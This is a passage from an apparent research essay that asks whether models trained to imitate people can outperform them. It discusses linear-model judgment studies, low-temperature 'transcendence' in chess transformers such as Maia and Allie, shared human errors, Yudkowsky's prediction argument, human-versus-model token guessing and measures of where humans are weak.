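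*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) tested this more thoroughly on three samples totaling 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The overall ratings correlated at 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. Formulas that combined the seven ratings using random weights, the same for every candidate, had average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. These consistent formulas beat the psychologists in 77% of runs in one sample and in every run in the other two.

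Yu and Kuncel also drew new random weights for each candidate. The psychologists beat these inconsistent formulas in 100%, 92% and 78% of runs. The psychologists evidently knew something about how to combine the ratings, but their inconsistency hurt their accuracy more than that knowledge helped it.

### How much of this is imitation?

Dawes's result is a serious problem for the claim that the improvement comes from copying an expert's policy. Most of the improvement seems to come from consistency, which any fixed formula has. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that models of judges will slightly improve on the judges under almost any realistic conditions, but did not specify when they would beat equal weights.

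The random formulas still relied on human knowledge, because people had chosen the cues and decided whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. If the signs of the weights had been random too, the formulas' average accuracy would have been about zero, because every formula would have been as likely to appear with all its signs reversed. The choice of cues also mattered. In Goldberg's data, equal weights on all 11 scores reached 0.34, but an existing formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it.

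A language model has to learn from human text which considerations matter and whether they count for or against a conclusion, whereas in Dawes's studies people chose the cues and their directions by hand. Making the model's answers consistent requires something besides imitation, such as low-temperature sampling. If small differences in how considerations are weighted matter as little for language models as they did for Dawes's formulas, even a rough imitator could outperform noisy judges once its answers were consistent.

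A language model might also keep some of the insight that a regression loses, because it isn't limited to weighted sums. *Decision System Engineering* considers the ideal case, in which a copy reproduces a judge's view exactly but leaves out the noise. Such a copy always improves on the judge, but the paper acknowledges that this follows from its assumptions, not from data.

The evidence from linear formulas also covers a fairly narrow range of tasks. Dawes expected these formulas to work where each cue shifts the prediction in the same direction regardless of the other cues, as when a higher test score always makes a student more likely to succeed. Mathematical proofs don't meet this condition, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof even if every other step is sound.

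## The averaging view tested in generative models

A generative model draws text or chess moves from a set of probabilities. Unlike Goldberg's formulas, it reproduces its sources' noise unless someone lowers the temperature, which makes the model choose the most probable options more often. Zhang and colleagues worked out when lowering the temperature is enough for a model to beat every person it learned from, then tested the idea on chess.

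### When the most popular answer beats the best expert

They call this outcome transcendence. In their setting, *k* experts answer questions, and each expert is a function that gives every possible answer a probability. A reward r(x, y) scores the answer *y* to the question *x*, and R(f) is the average reward that *f* earns on a set of test questions. A model f̂ transcends the experts f₁ to fₖ if

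R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is Cunningham's strong sense of beating people, with rewards in place of squared errors.

Proposition 1 is the limit at T = 1. It assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and experts who are equally likely to answer any question. The model's reward is then the average of theirs:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Proposition 2 keeps these assumptions and lowers the temperature. As T approaches zero, the model's reward approaches what it would earn by always giving the experts' most popular answer. The model transcends at every temperature below some threshold if, and only if, that answer earns more on average than the best expert does. Proposition 2 does not establish when this condition holds, but Propositions 3 and 4 each give a case where it does.

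Proposition 3 assumes a single expert who sometimes picks an answer at random and otherwise gives the best one. Suppose a chess player has 20 legal moves and picks at random 90% of the time. The player makes the best move 14.5% of the time and each of the others 4.5% of the time. The best move is still the most common, so a model that learns from this player and always plays the most common move plays perfectly.

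Proposition 4 assumes several specialists, each perfect in one field and guessing at random in the others, with test questions from at least two fields. With ten specialists, ten equally common fields and 20 possible answers to each question, the right answer gets 14.5% of the vote and each wrong one gets 4.5%. Each specialist is right 14.5% of the time overall, while the model is always right.

Both cases assume that errors scatter evenly over all the possible answers, which is about as favourable an assumption as possible. The propositions show that imitators can surpass their sources, but only a test on human data can show whether human errors are scattered enough for that to happen.

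### Chess models that learned from weak players

Chess suits such a test because ratings put all players on one scale. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%. Zhang and colleagues used games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is around 1500. They trained three transformers with 50 million parameters each, the first on games between players rated below 1000, the second below 1300 and the third below 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in written records such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". They were not given a picture of the board, the rules or any ratings.

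Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At T = 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, nearly 500 and about 200 points above the best players in their data. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts.

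To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared the moves it made at T = 0.001 with those it would have made at T = 1. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model still chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%. Most of the gain seems to have come from avoiding serious mistakes at a few critical moments.

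The model capped at 1500 did no better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not diverse enough. They reason that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. To check, they measured how varied people's moves were in common positions and found less variety as the cap rose. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so this check leaves out much of the middle of the game.

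All three models ended up at roughly the same strength, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play much better than 1500 from a written list of moves. Three models are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

### Maia and the problem of copying strong players

The idea for the experiment came from Maia, a family of chess models built to play like people of a given rating. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes a separate model trained for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Unlike ordinary chess programs, the models choose moves without searching through possible continuations. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, the developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, report that each version plays above the level of the players it learned from. They compare the 1100 version to "a committee of 1100-rated players"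 whose individual mistakes average out.

Its record fits that description. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the 1100 version's rating in blitz, a fast form of chess, as 1487. Undated pages on Lichess put it between 1520 and 1576 at other speeds. By contrast, Lichess has shown the version that learned from players rated 1900 at 1686 in blitz, about 200 points below those players.

The versions also seem to be much closer in strength than the players they imitate. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the chess blogger jk_182 gave three of them 20,552 puzzles. Counting only the first move of each solution, the 1100, 1500 and 1900 versions performed at ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. Puzzle and game ratings aren't directly comparable, but models trained on players 800 points apart were almost equally good at tactics.

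Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move in a single pass may be unable to copy the moves they find this way. In that case, the 1900 version falls short because it imitates its sources poorly, whether or not their errors are scattered.

Results from a larger model, Allie, support this. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie on 91 million Lichess games, with the players' ratings as part of the input so that it could imitate any level. In online games against people, Allie first sampled at T = 1 while imitating its opponents' level. It performed at 1134 against players rated 1100, much as an exact copy would, but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. Always playing the most probable move raised the latter figure to 2260, still well below the players it was imitating. Adding a search through future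 moves raised it to 2528. The search was guided by estimates of who was winning, which Allie had also learned from human games.

Across these models, the benefit of imitation shrinks as the sources get stronger, and models trained on the strongest sources play worse than those sources. Models may therefore pass weak performers first, both because weak performers' errors may be more scattered and because their play contains less skill that a model could fail to copy. But these results compare weak and strong players of one game, not tasks that people in general do badly or well.

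### Three routes past the sources

Unlike chess players, who all work on the same kind of problem, writers know about different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. In denoising, the sources' scattered errors cancel out. In selection, the imitator answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In generalisation, it combines facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

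Abreu and colleagues invented a world so that they could control exactly what each simulated source knew. They took a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, countries and other things, and used a language model to replace the real names with fictional ones. They then gave each source its own version of the graph with some of the facts changed. A false fact might name the wrong country, but never a person where a country belonged. The sources produced paragraphs of simple sentences about this world, and Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on those paragraphs.

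In the denoising test, 100 sources each had about 20% of the facts right and erred independently, so for a typical fact about 20 sources agreed on the truth and the other 80 gave many different falsehoods. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer, but stayed close to 20% when it sampled at temperature 1.

Selection can work even without a lower temperature. Suppose a lawyer and an entomologist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 60%. If they write equally often about both, a model that imitates them at T = 1 also scores 60%. If each instead writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. Proposition 1 doesn't apply here because it assumes every expert is equally likely to answer every question.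 Zhang and colleagues noted this possible exception but did not explore it.

For two sources, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both of them at T = 1 only if

E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₓ(fₐ) is how well source *a* does on question *x*, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about *x* comes from *a*. The condition is that, on the whole, the source that is better on a question also writes more about it. Even when this condition holds, if *a* is better at everything, mixing in *b*'s answers can only lower the score below *a*'s.

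Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing the graph into 5,000 fields and giving each source a different mix of expertise. Even when each source knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough sources. Accuracy improved as the sources kept more strictly to what they knew. But even at the loosest setting, a source was five times as likely to write down a given fact in a field it knew perfectly as in one it knew nothing about.

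Real writers probably don't always stick to subjects they know. Entomologists may write most of the material on beetle anatomy, but people with no special knowledge write a great deal about diets and the stock market. Selection also can't help when even the specialists are bad at a task, as may be true of spotting lies, because the model has no better group to imitate.

Abreu and colleagues tested generalisation with questions that required two facts known to different sources, such as where the composer of a song was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often occur together. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly, although Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem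 into one of selection. A vote among the sources could not have produced these answers, because none of them knew both facts.

### When people share the same mistake

Denoising depends on each wrong answer being less popular than the right one. Suppose 40% of the people who write about a question get it right. The table shows the chance, at three temperatures, that a model that imitates them exactly answers correctly.

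| What the other 60% write | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different wrong answers, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One wrong answer for 45%, another for 15% | 40% | 42% | 0% |
| The same wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature, also called sharpening, removes noise but strengthens shared bias, such as the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In the middle row, a slightly lower temperature helps a little, but lowering it all the way makes the model wrong every time.

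At a temperature close to zero, an exact imitator's score is the share of questions on which the most popular answer is right. The writers' accuracy is 40% in every row, so predicting the imitator's score requires knowing which wrong answers they give.

Longer answers are more complicated because language models generate them one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature at each token is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. For example, if all six wrong answers in the first row of the table began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 60%. At a very low temperature, the model would start with that word and then have to give a wrong answer, even though the right answer is the most probable complete answer.

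A common way around this is to sample many complete answers and take the most frequent one, but this is still a vote and has the same weakness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared a language model's answers with and without written reasoning on five benchmarks. With reasoning, the model made fewer errors, but they were concentrated on fewer different wrong answers, which makes voting less useful. The study also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, and none reliably improved on a plain vote across 280 combinations of method, model and test.

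Another option is to poll different models. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), this helps only as far as the models make different mistakes. The right answer wins the vote when the errors are spread across different wrong answers, but a wrong answer can get a majority if enough models choose it. Repeated samples from a single model can still be useful, since how strongly they agree may be a better guide to whether the answer is right, even when the answers are less accurate.

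Different models don't necessarily make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Goldberg's averaged panel also fell short of its best member. Some of the agreement is due to chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. The models' mistakes may also come from their later training as well as from human text.

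In chess, we can see directly which mistakes people share. Anderson and colleagues report that even when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. But much of human play remains hard to predict. The latest version, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the best predictor so far. Some of the remaining moves are noise that a vote would remove, but others are choices between equally good moves.

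In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single model that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's most probable move is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher settings. At the lowest setting, with a temperature close to zero, Maia-2 would always play these blunders. Jiao and colleagues picked the positions for this pattern, so the number doesn't indicate how common shared blunders are.

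Jiao and colleagues also asked whether the model lacks the information to play better at low settings or just doesn't use it. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the model's internal state with about 96% accuracy, and the setting made almost no difference. They then retrained only the output layer, which turns this internal state into a move, to choose the best moves. In new positions of the same kind, at settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

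So the model had most of the information it needed to avoid these blunders, but imitation had trained it to make them anyway. Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, though, so that information may have come from the strong ones. A model trained only on the games of people who make these blunders would be a harder test.

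## The view that prediction demands more than human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that imitation training can in principle go much further than recovering answers that people already favour, the limit set by the averaging view, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. His main example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote that line picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model predicting the line sees 8633 first and must find the two primes.

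Training rewards a model for finding the prime factors. A model that recognised this kind of list but couldn't factor numbers might spread its guesses evenly over the 21 two-digit primes. Its penalty on the first prime would be about 3.0, compared with almost none for a model that could factor. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers this way. He uses the example only to show that a predictor may need more ability than the writer had.

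This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that an exact imitator, sampled at T = 1, never beats the best of its sources. The proof compares the model with the answers in the text, which are always right on this list. The person who wrote the list would do much worse if someone else supplied the products and asked for the primes. Human baselines come from people seeing a question for the first time, so an exact imitator could beat its own writers on a test without contradicting the proof.

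Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. People make mistakes without trying, but to predict a mistake, a model has to know something about when and how the person making it goes wrong. He compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character by working out which errors the character would make. Playing the part well doesn't make her error-prone. He also points out that people may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Because the model's task is so different from a person's, he would be surprised if the model ended up thinking as people do.

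### Text that records more than its writers understood

A scientist can copy a measurement into a results section without being able to explain it, and a reporter can describe an event that nobody predicted. Predicting such text well takes knowledge of whatever produced the measurement or the event. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of medical case histories. Their writers only had to note what happened to each patient. A model can improve its predictions somewhat by learning that "cough" and "fever" tend to appear together, but to predict the rest of a history accurately it needs something like a theory of the disease.

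If this view is right, a bias that people share need not limit a model that imitates them. In domain B of the earlier example, people's estimates average 120 when the true value is 100. A model that has read only the estimates has no way to correct them. But if the text also includes later measurements, a model will incur a lower penalty if it learns the bias and predicts measurements about 20 below the estimates.

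Cunningham calls a related possibility "better priors". A prior is an assumption that a learner brings to the data, so two learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same observations. For example, a model trained on astronomical records might detect a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.

Whether anyone would find out that a model can predict better than people depends on the prompt. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. If given the start of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict what an observer would actually see. When Cunningham wrote the essay in 2023, he knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

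### Combining what different people know

Cunningham also works through a case in which a model can answer a question that none of its writers could. There are three hidden numbers, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and each question asks for their sum with some of the signs changed. One person, here called Anna, has seen the answers to two questions, and another, Ben, has seen the answers to two as well:

| | First question | Second question | What the person can work out |
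|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ | w₁ − w₂ + w₃ | w₂ |
| Ben | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ | w₁ + w₂ − w₃ | w₃ |

Neither person can be sure of w₁ − w₂ − w₃, because calculating it requires knowing both w₂ and w₃. A model that has read both people's records can calculate it by subtracting 2w₂ and 2w₃ from the full sum, w₁ + w₂ + w₃.

Suppose the hidden numbers are 10, 3 and 2, so the right answer is 5. Anna has seen the answers 15 and 9, from which she can work out that w₂ is 3 and that w₁ and w₃ add up to 12. In Cunningham's model, people split a total evenly when they can't work out its parts, so she takes w₁ and w₃ to be 6 each and answers −3. Ben reasons the same way from what he has seen and answers −2. Their average is −2.5, which is further from the right answer than Ben's own. Averaging their answers can't produce 5, but the AI model gets 5 by combining their observations.

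This works only because Anna and Ben write down what they have seen and nothing else. Cunningham conjectures that if they also wrote down their guesses about every other question, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then also answer −2.5, and it would give 5.5 for Anna's second question, although she knows the answer is 9. People's guesses about things they don't know can therefore do more damage than noise would, because they obscure the observations a model needs.

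Abreu and colleagues' tests with an invented world are evidence that language models can combine facts like this. There is less evidence from real text. Cunningham points to GPT-3, which handled questions in Catalan fairly well although only 0.02% of its training text was in that language. It could presumably answer some questions in Catalan whose answers no Catalan speaker knew. He had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could. Newer models have also had reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show whether training on prediction alone is enough.

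His last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use in making judgments but can't put into words. Someone may recognize a persuasive slogan without being able to explain why it's persuasive or write one themselves. A model trained on enough of that person's judgments would contain the same knowledge in a form a computer can search. If slogans varied in 20 yes-or-no features, there would be about a million combinations, and a program could score them all and pick the best.

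The search is a step that imitation doesn't provide. In Cunningham's example, researchers trained a model to write summaries that people would rate highly, and people preferred its summaries to human ones 70% of the time. He doubts the comparison was fair, since the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. The gap between recognising good work and producing it also affects how far human raters can guide a model.

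### Knowledge that a prompt leaves out

A large language model is trained on far more of Wikipedia than anyone could read, and on code in more programming languages than any programmer knows. But when a prompt seems to come from a schoolchild, the likely continuation shows only a schoolchild's knowledge. So a model might have superhuman knowledge and still write like an ordinary person whenever the text calls for it.

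How easily a developer could bring out the rest of a model's ability depends on what the model has learned. In *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?*, Joar Skalse and a co-author list several possibilities. At one extreme, the model contains a separate imitation of each person or subculture and picks the one that fits the prompt. Further training could then only turn it into a slightly different person. At the other extreme, the model has one general picture of the world and works out what each writer would know and say. Further training might then get it to imitate an imagined writer who knows everything and reasons very well, and the model could surpass everyone in its data. Skalse and the co-author spent less than an hour on the list and expected each entry to be wrong in some way.

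The first extreme is hard to believe in its strict form, because the model's knowledge would have to be stored so that no prompt or further training could ever bring out more than one person's share. More plausibly, some knowledge emerges only when a prompt has a certain style, so no single prompt reaches all of it. In a small example from chess, Maia-2 copied beginners' blunders even though it had most of the information it needed to avoid them.

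### People against models at predicting text

If prediction takes more than human ability, models should beat people at it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this on passages of ordinary web text.

In the first experiment, 60 people guessed a passage one token at a time, seeing the right token after each guess. They were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

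Imitation training scores probabilities, not single guesses, so the second experiment tried to measure the probabilities people would give. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 2 to the power L, where L is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the token that came next. A perplexity of 20 means the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

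Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens at a time, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked for comparisons. Each of 54 participants saw the start of a text and two candidate tokens, one of them the real next token and the other drawn from the small model GPT-2. They chose one of 11 percentages, from 1% to 99%, to show how likely each candidate was to be the real one. If h(x) is the probability people give to token x, and y is the real token, then

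h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only three tokens were possible, for example, and people thought the other two were twice as likely and just as likely as the real one, the ratios would be 1, 2 and 1, and the real token's probability would be 1/4. The researchers estimated the sum for each of 120 prompts from a small sample of candidates, using 1,640 comparisons in all. People's estimated perplexity came out higher than the language models'.

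The second result is weaker because it depends on the assumption that all the participants had the same probabilities in mind, and because some of them found the scoring confusing. People are also bad at putting numbers on their beliefs, so the experiment may have measured how well they do that as much as how well they predict text.

Critics consider the contest unfair to people. Tokens often split words in odd places, and the players had at most a few hours' practice, whereas the Go champions whom computers beat had trained for years. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They think some people might overtake medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger ones. They also cite an earlier study in which an ensemble of 50 people guessed 28% of a podcast transcript correctly and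 GPT-2 guessed 36%.

A deeper objection is that the brain may predict language very well in ways that people can't report by typing guesses. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-3 understood language better than people did. But GPT-3 still did better on the task as set, and any human baseline measures only what people can express in the form the test allows.

### What reading times suggest

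Reading speed offers a way to measure people's predictions without asking them to guess. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare the time readers spend on each word with the probability a model gives it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that in early studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better, but that from about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite. Upcoming words are more predictable to these models than to readers, and Oh and Linzen argue that this is why the models no longer match readers well.

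One explanation for why language models predict text better than people do is that they have better memory of two kinds. Meta's Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million by the age of 12. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", which many readers have never learned or have forgotten. In reading-time data, proper names were much more predictable to models than to people, and the gap was wider for larger models.

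Models also have near-perfect access to the text they have just read. When a passage repeats, they, unlike people, give its words probabilities close to 100% the second time. Restricting a model's access to earlier words usually makes it match readers better. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as observational and preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory.

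Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They think reading times depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually move on from a word within a quarter of a second, and the brain has to plan the eye movement even earlier, probably before it has fully combined the previous word with the rest of the sentence. On this account, models match reading times best early in training, when they have learned these simple statistics and little else.

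They tested this with three families of models, at many points in training, on two sets of eye-tracking data, one from 470 people reading short passages and one from 14 people reading a novel. The more closely a model's probabilities followed two-word statistics, the better those probabilities explained how long readers' eyes first stayed on a word. The correlation between the fit to two-word statistics and the fit to reading times was between 0.97 and 0.99 in every combination of models and data.

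If Michaelov and Levy are right that reading times reflect only people's quickest and shallowest predictions, the declining match with reading times is poor evidence of how far models have overtaken people. They note that stronger models better explain some other measures of language processing. The guessing experiments are more direct evidence. The advantage that Oh and Linzen describe is mostly in memory, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about working out hidden causes, which neither kind of study tested separately.

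### From a hard task to an able model

A model may not learn to do everything its training task demands. *Quick thoughts on language models* objects that Yudkowsky's examples show only that perfect prediction would be far beyond human ability, not that current methods will get anywhere near it.

Like a language model, the human brain may learn from a prediction task with no upper limit, yet people's abilities remain limited. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the theory of predictive coding, according to which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Predicting that input perfectly would take a complete theory of physics, since some of what people see comes from instruments such as particle colliders. Alexander himself concludes that knowing what task a brain or language model was trained on reveals little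 about how it thinks.

The evidence that brains predict upcoming words is weaker than it once seemed. Two research groups had found brain activity that appeared to represent a word before the listener heard it. As Antonello (2026) explains in *Language Models*, Inés Schönmann and colleagues have since reproduced the pattern with systems that can't predict anything, including a plain representation of the sound. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, as in "Statue of Liberty", so a record of the current word alone can look like a prediction of the next. This removes one of the more direct arguments for predictive coding, though it doesn't refute the theory. Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that human ability isn't enough to predict text perfectly, doesn't depend on how brains learn.

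Limited systems also have to prioritise what they learn. Suppose that one token in a million is a prime factor in a list like Yudkowsky's. Learning to factor would reduce a model's average penalty by only about 0.000003, and using the same capacity for grammar or common facts would probably reduce it more. Similarly, the easiest way to predict a systematic human error may be to reproduce the reasoning that leads to it, and predicting a random slip may take more resources than the improvement justifies. In both cases, the model would end up more like the people it imitates than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

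Even when a model acquires the ability, its ordinary output may not reveal it, because a perfect predictor of a mediocre writer writes mediocre text. GPT-2 seemed to predict tokens about as well as people, or better, but it wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences in wording that matter little to readers. A model can therefore be better than people at its training task and still be worse at nearly everything they use language for.

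### What the view forecasts

If this view is right, models will surpass people first at predicting text, and then at inferring its hidden causes, such as who wrote it, what the writer knew and what happened next. The guessing experiments support the first part, at least when models are compared with people who have had little practice. Tests of whether models can infer a writer's traits are more direct evidence about the second.

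This view also implies that models would surpass people in different fields first. Under the averaging view, models gain most where people's judgments are noisiest. If models learn the causes behind the text, it matters more whether the text records how things turned out. Models could then overtake people even on questions that most people get wrong, if enough documents describe both the situation and the outcome. They should gain much less where people have recorded only their opinions and not who was right.

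## Where people are unusually weak, and why

People misjudge who is lying, set very different prices for the same insurance policy and lose track of sums in their heads. These failures have different causes, and the three views of imitation differ on which a model would inherit. To compare the views, we need a way to identify the tasks people are weak at that doesn't depend on whether machines do them better. Otherwise, models would surpass people at their weakest tasks by definition.

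### Measuring weakness

One yardstick is how far people fall short of the best achievable score. To compare tasks, we can calculate how much of the distance from guessing to that score people cover:

(people's score − score from guessing) / (best achievable score − score from guessing)

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no special training or aids and were right 54% of the time on average, which is 8% of the way from guessing (50%) to perfect accuracy.

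Perfect lie detection may be impossible, because a lie need not leave any visible trace. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) combined 144 samples in which researchers had recorded several features of each speaker's words or behaviour and fitted an equation to tell lies from truths. It estimated that such equations would be right about 68% of the time on new statements. People get 22% of the way from chance to that level of accuracy.

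People do much better at deciding whether two photos show the same stranger. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) tested people on 20 difficult pairs of photos. The score is the chance that someone gives a higher rating to a pair showing the same person than to a pair showing different people, so guessing again scores 50%. The 106 people with no relevant experience scored 76.2%, and forensic laboratories, which mostly worked in teams, scored 97.4%. The novices got 55% of the way from guessing to the laboratories' score.

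Not everyone agrees that people are poor lie detectors. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that an average accuracy of 54% is reliably above chance, and that the same result looks much better as a standardised difference. By that measure, Bond and DePaulo found the ability to be larger than about 60% of the effects in social psychology. But the measure divides the average margin above chance by how much judges' scores vary, so a small margin can look large if everyone scores about the same.

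Another measure of how weak people are at a task is how simple a formula or device can be and still beat them. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* compares multiplication with chess. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, while IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to narrowly beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By this measure, people are much worse at multiplication than at chess.

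Comparisons with formulas can be unfair to people. As Hartwig and Bond note, researchers can fit an equation only when they have many statements from similar situations and already know which ones are lies. The people in lie detection studies usually hear a stranger briefly and have no such examples to learn from. A formula's score shows that the evidence contains useful information, but not that people had a fair chance to find it.

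A third possibility is to compare ordinary people with the best people. In the face-matching test, trained forensic examiners scored 91.0% and super-recognisers, who are untrained but naturally good with faces, scored 88.0%, both well ahead of the novices. But in lie detection there may be no real experts. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individuals in a large set of studies reached about 75%, which is no higher than the luckiest of that many people would score by guessing.

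A small gap between people can mean that everyone is good at a task or that everyone is bad at it. People barely beat guessing at detecting lies, for example, but lie detection would hardly count as a weakness if we looked only at this gap. The distance from the best achievable score and the comparison with simple devices are therefore better tests of weakness. The gap between people is more useful for finding out whether a weakness is universal.

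### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because animals have been evolving perception and movement for up to a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this account, reasoning isn't especially difficult, and people just aren't very good at it yet.

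*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) turns this into a forecasting rule. Natural selection should have left little variation in skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction. So the larger the gap on a task between the median person and the best people with the same amount of training, the sooner machines should take it over. Erdil expects parts of mathematics, scientific research and software engineering to be automated early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later.

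Lie detection fits this rule badly. Spotting liars is presumably an old and useful skill, and people differ little at it, so by this rule machines should struggle to match them. But people are not very good at it, so machines have little to match. Face matching doesn't fit Moravec's explanation well either, because it is a form of perception and people do it poorly. The same people recognise familiar faces extremely well, which suggests that evolution prepared them for that task but not for face matching. Erdil treats differences in ability between people as only one signal among many.

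Nobody has tested the paradox, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A proper test would plot how hard each task in a broad sample is for people against how hard it is for machines. Narayanan thinks researchers mostly discuss the tasks where the two differ and give little attention to those that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving these out would make human and machine difficulty look like opposites even if they were unrelated.

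The same problem could affect the claim that models surpass people first where people are weakest. A list of tasks that people do badly and models do well is not enough to support it. We also have to count the tasks that both do badly and the tasks that both do well.

Hindsight can also distort judgments about where people are weak. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* observes that expert performance on tests such as the bar exam used to seem like a high standard, and looks less impressive now that machines have caught up. The best protection is to use measurements that predate the machines. Psychologists had documented poor lie detection, inconsistent professional judgment and poor face matching well before modern language models existed. The figures below for recognising AI-written text and predicting study results lack this protection, because researchers collected them partly to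 compare people with language models.

### Eight weak tasks

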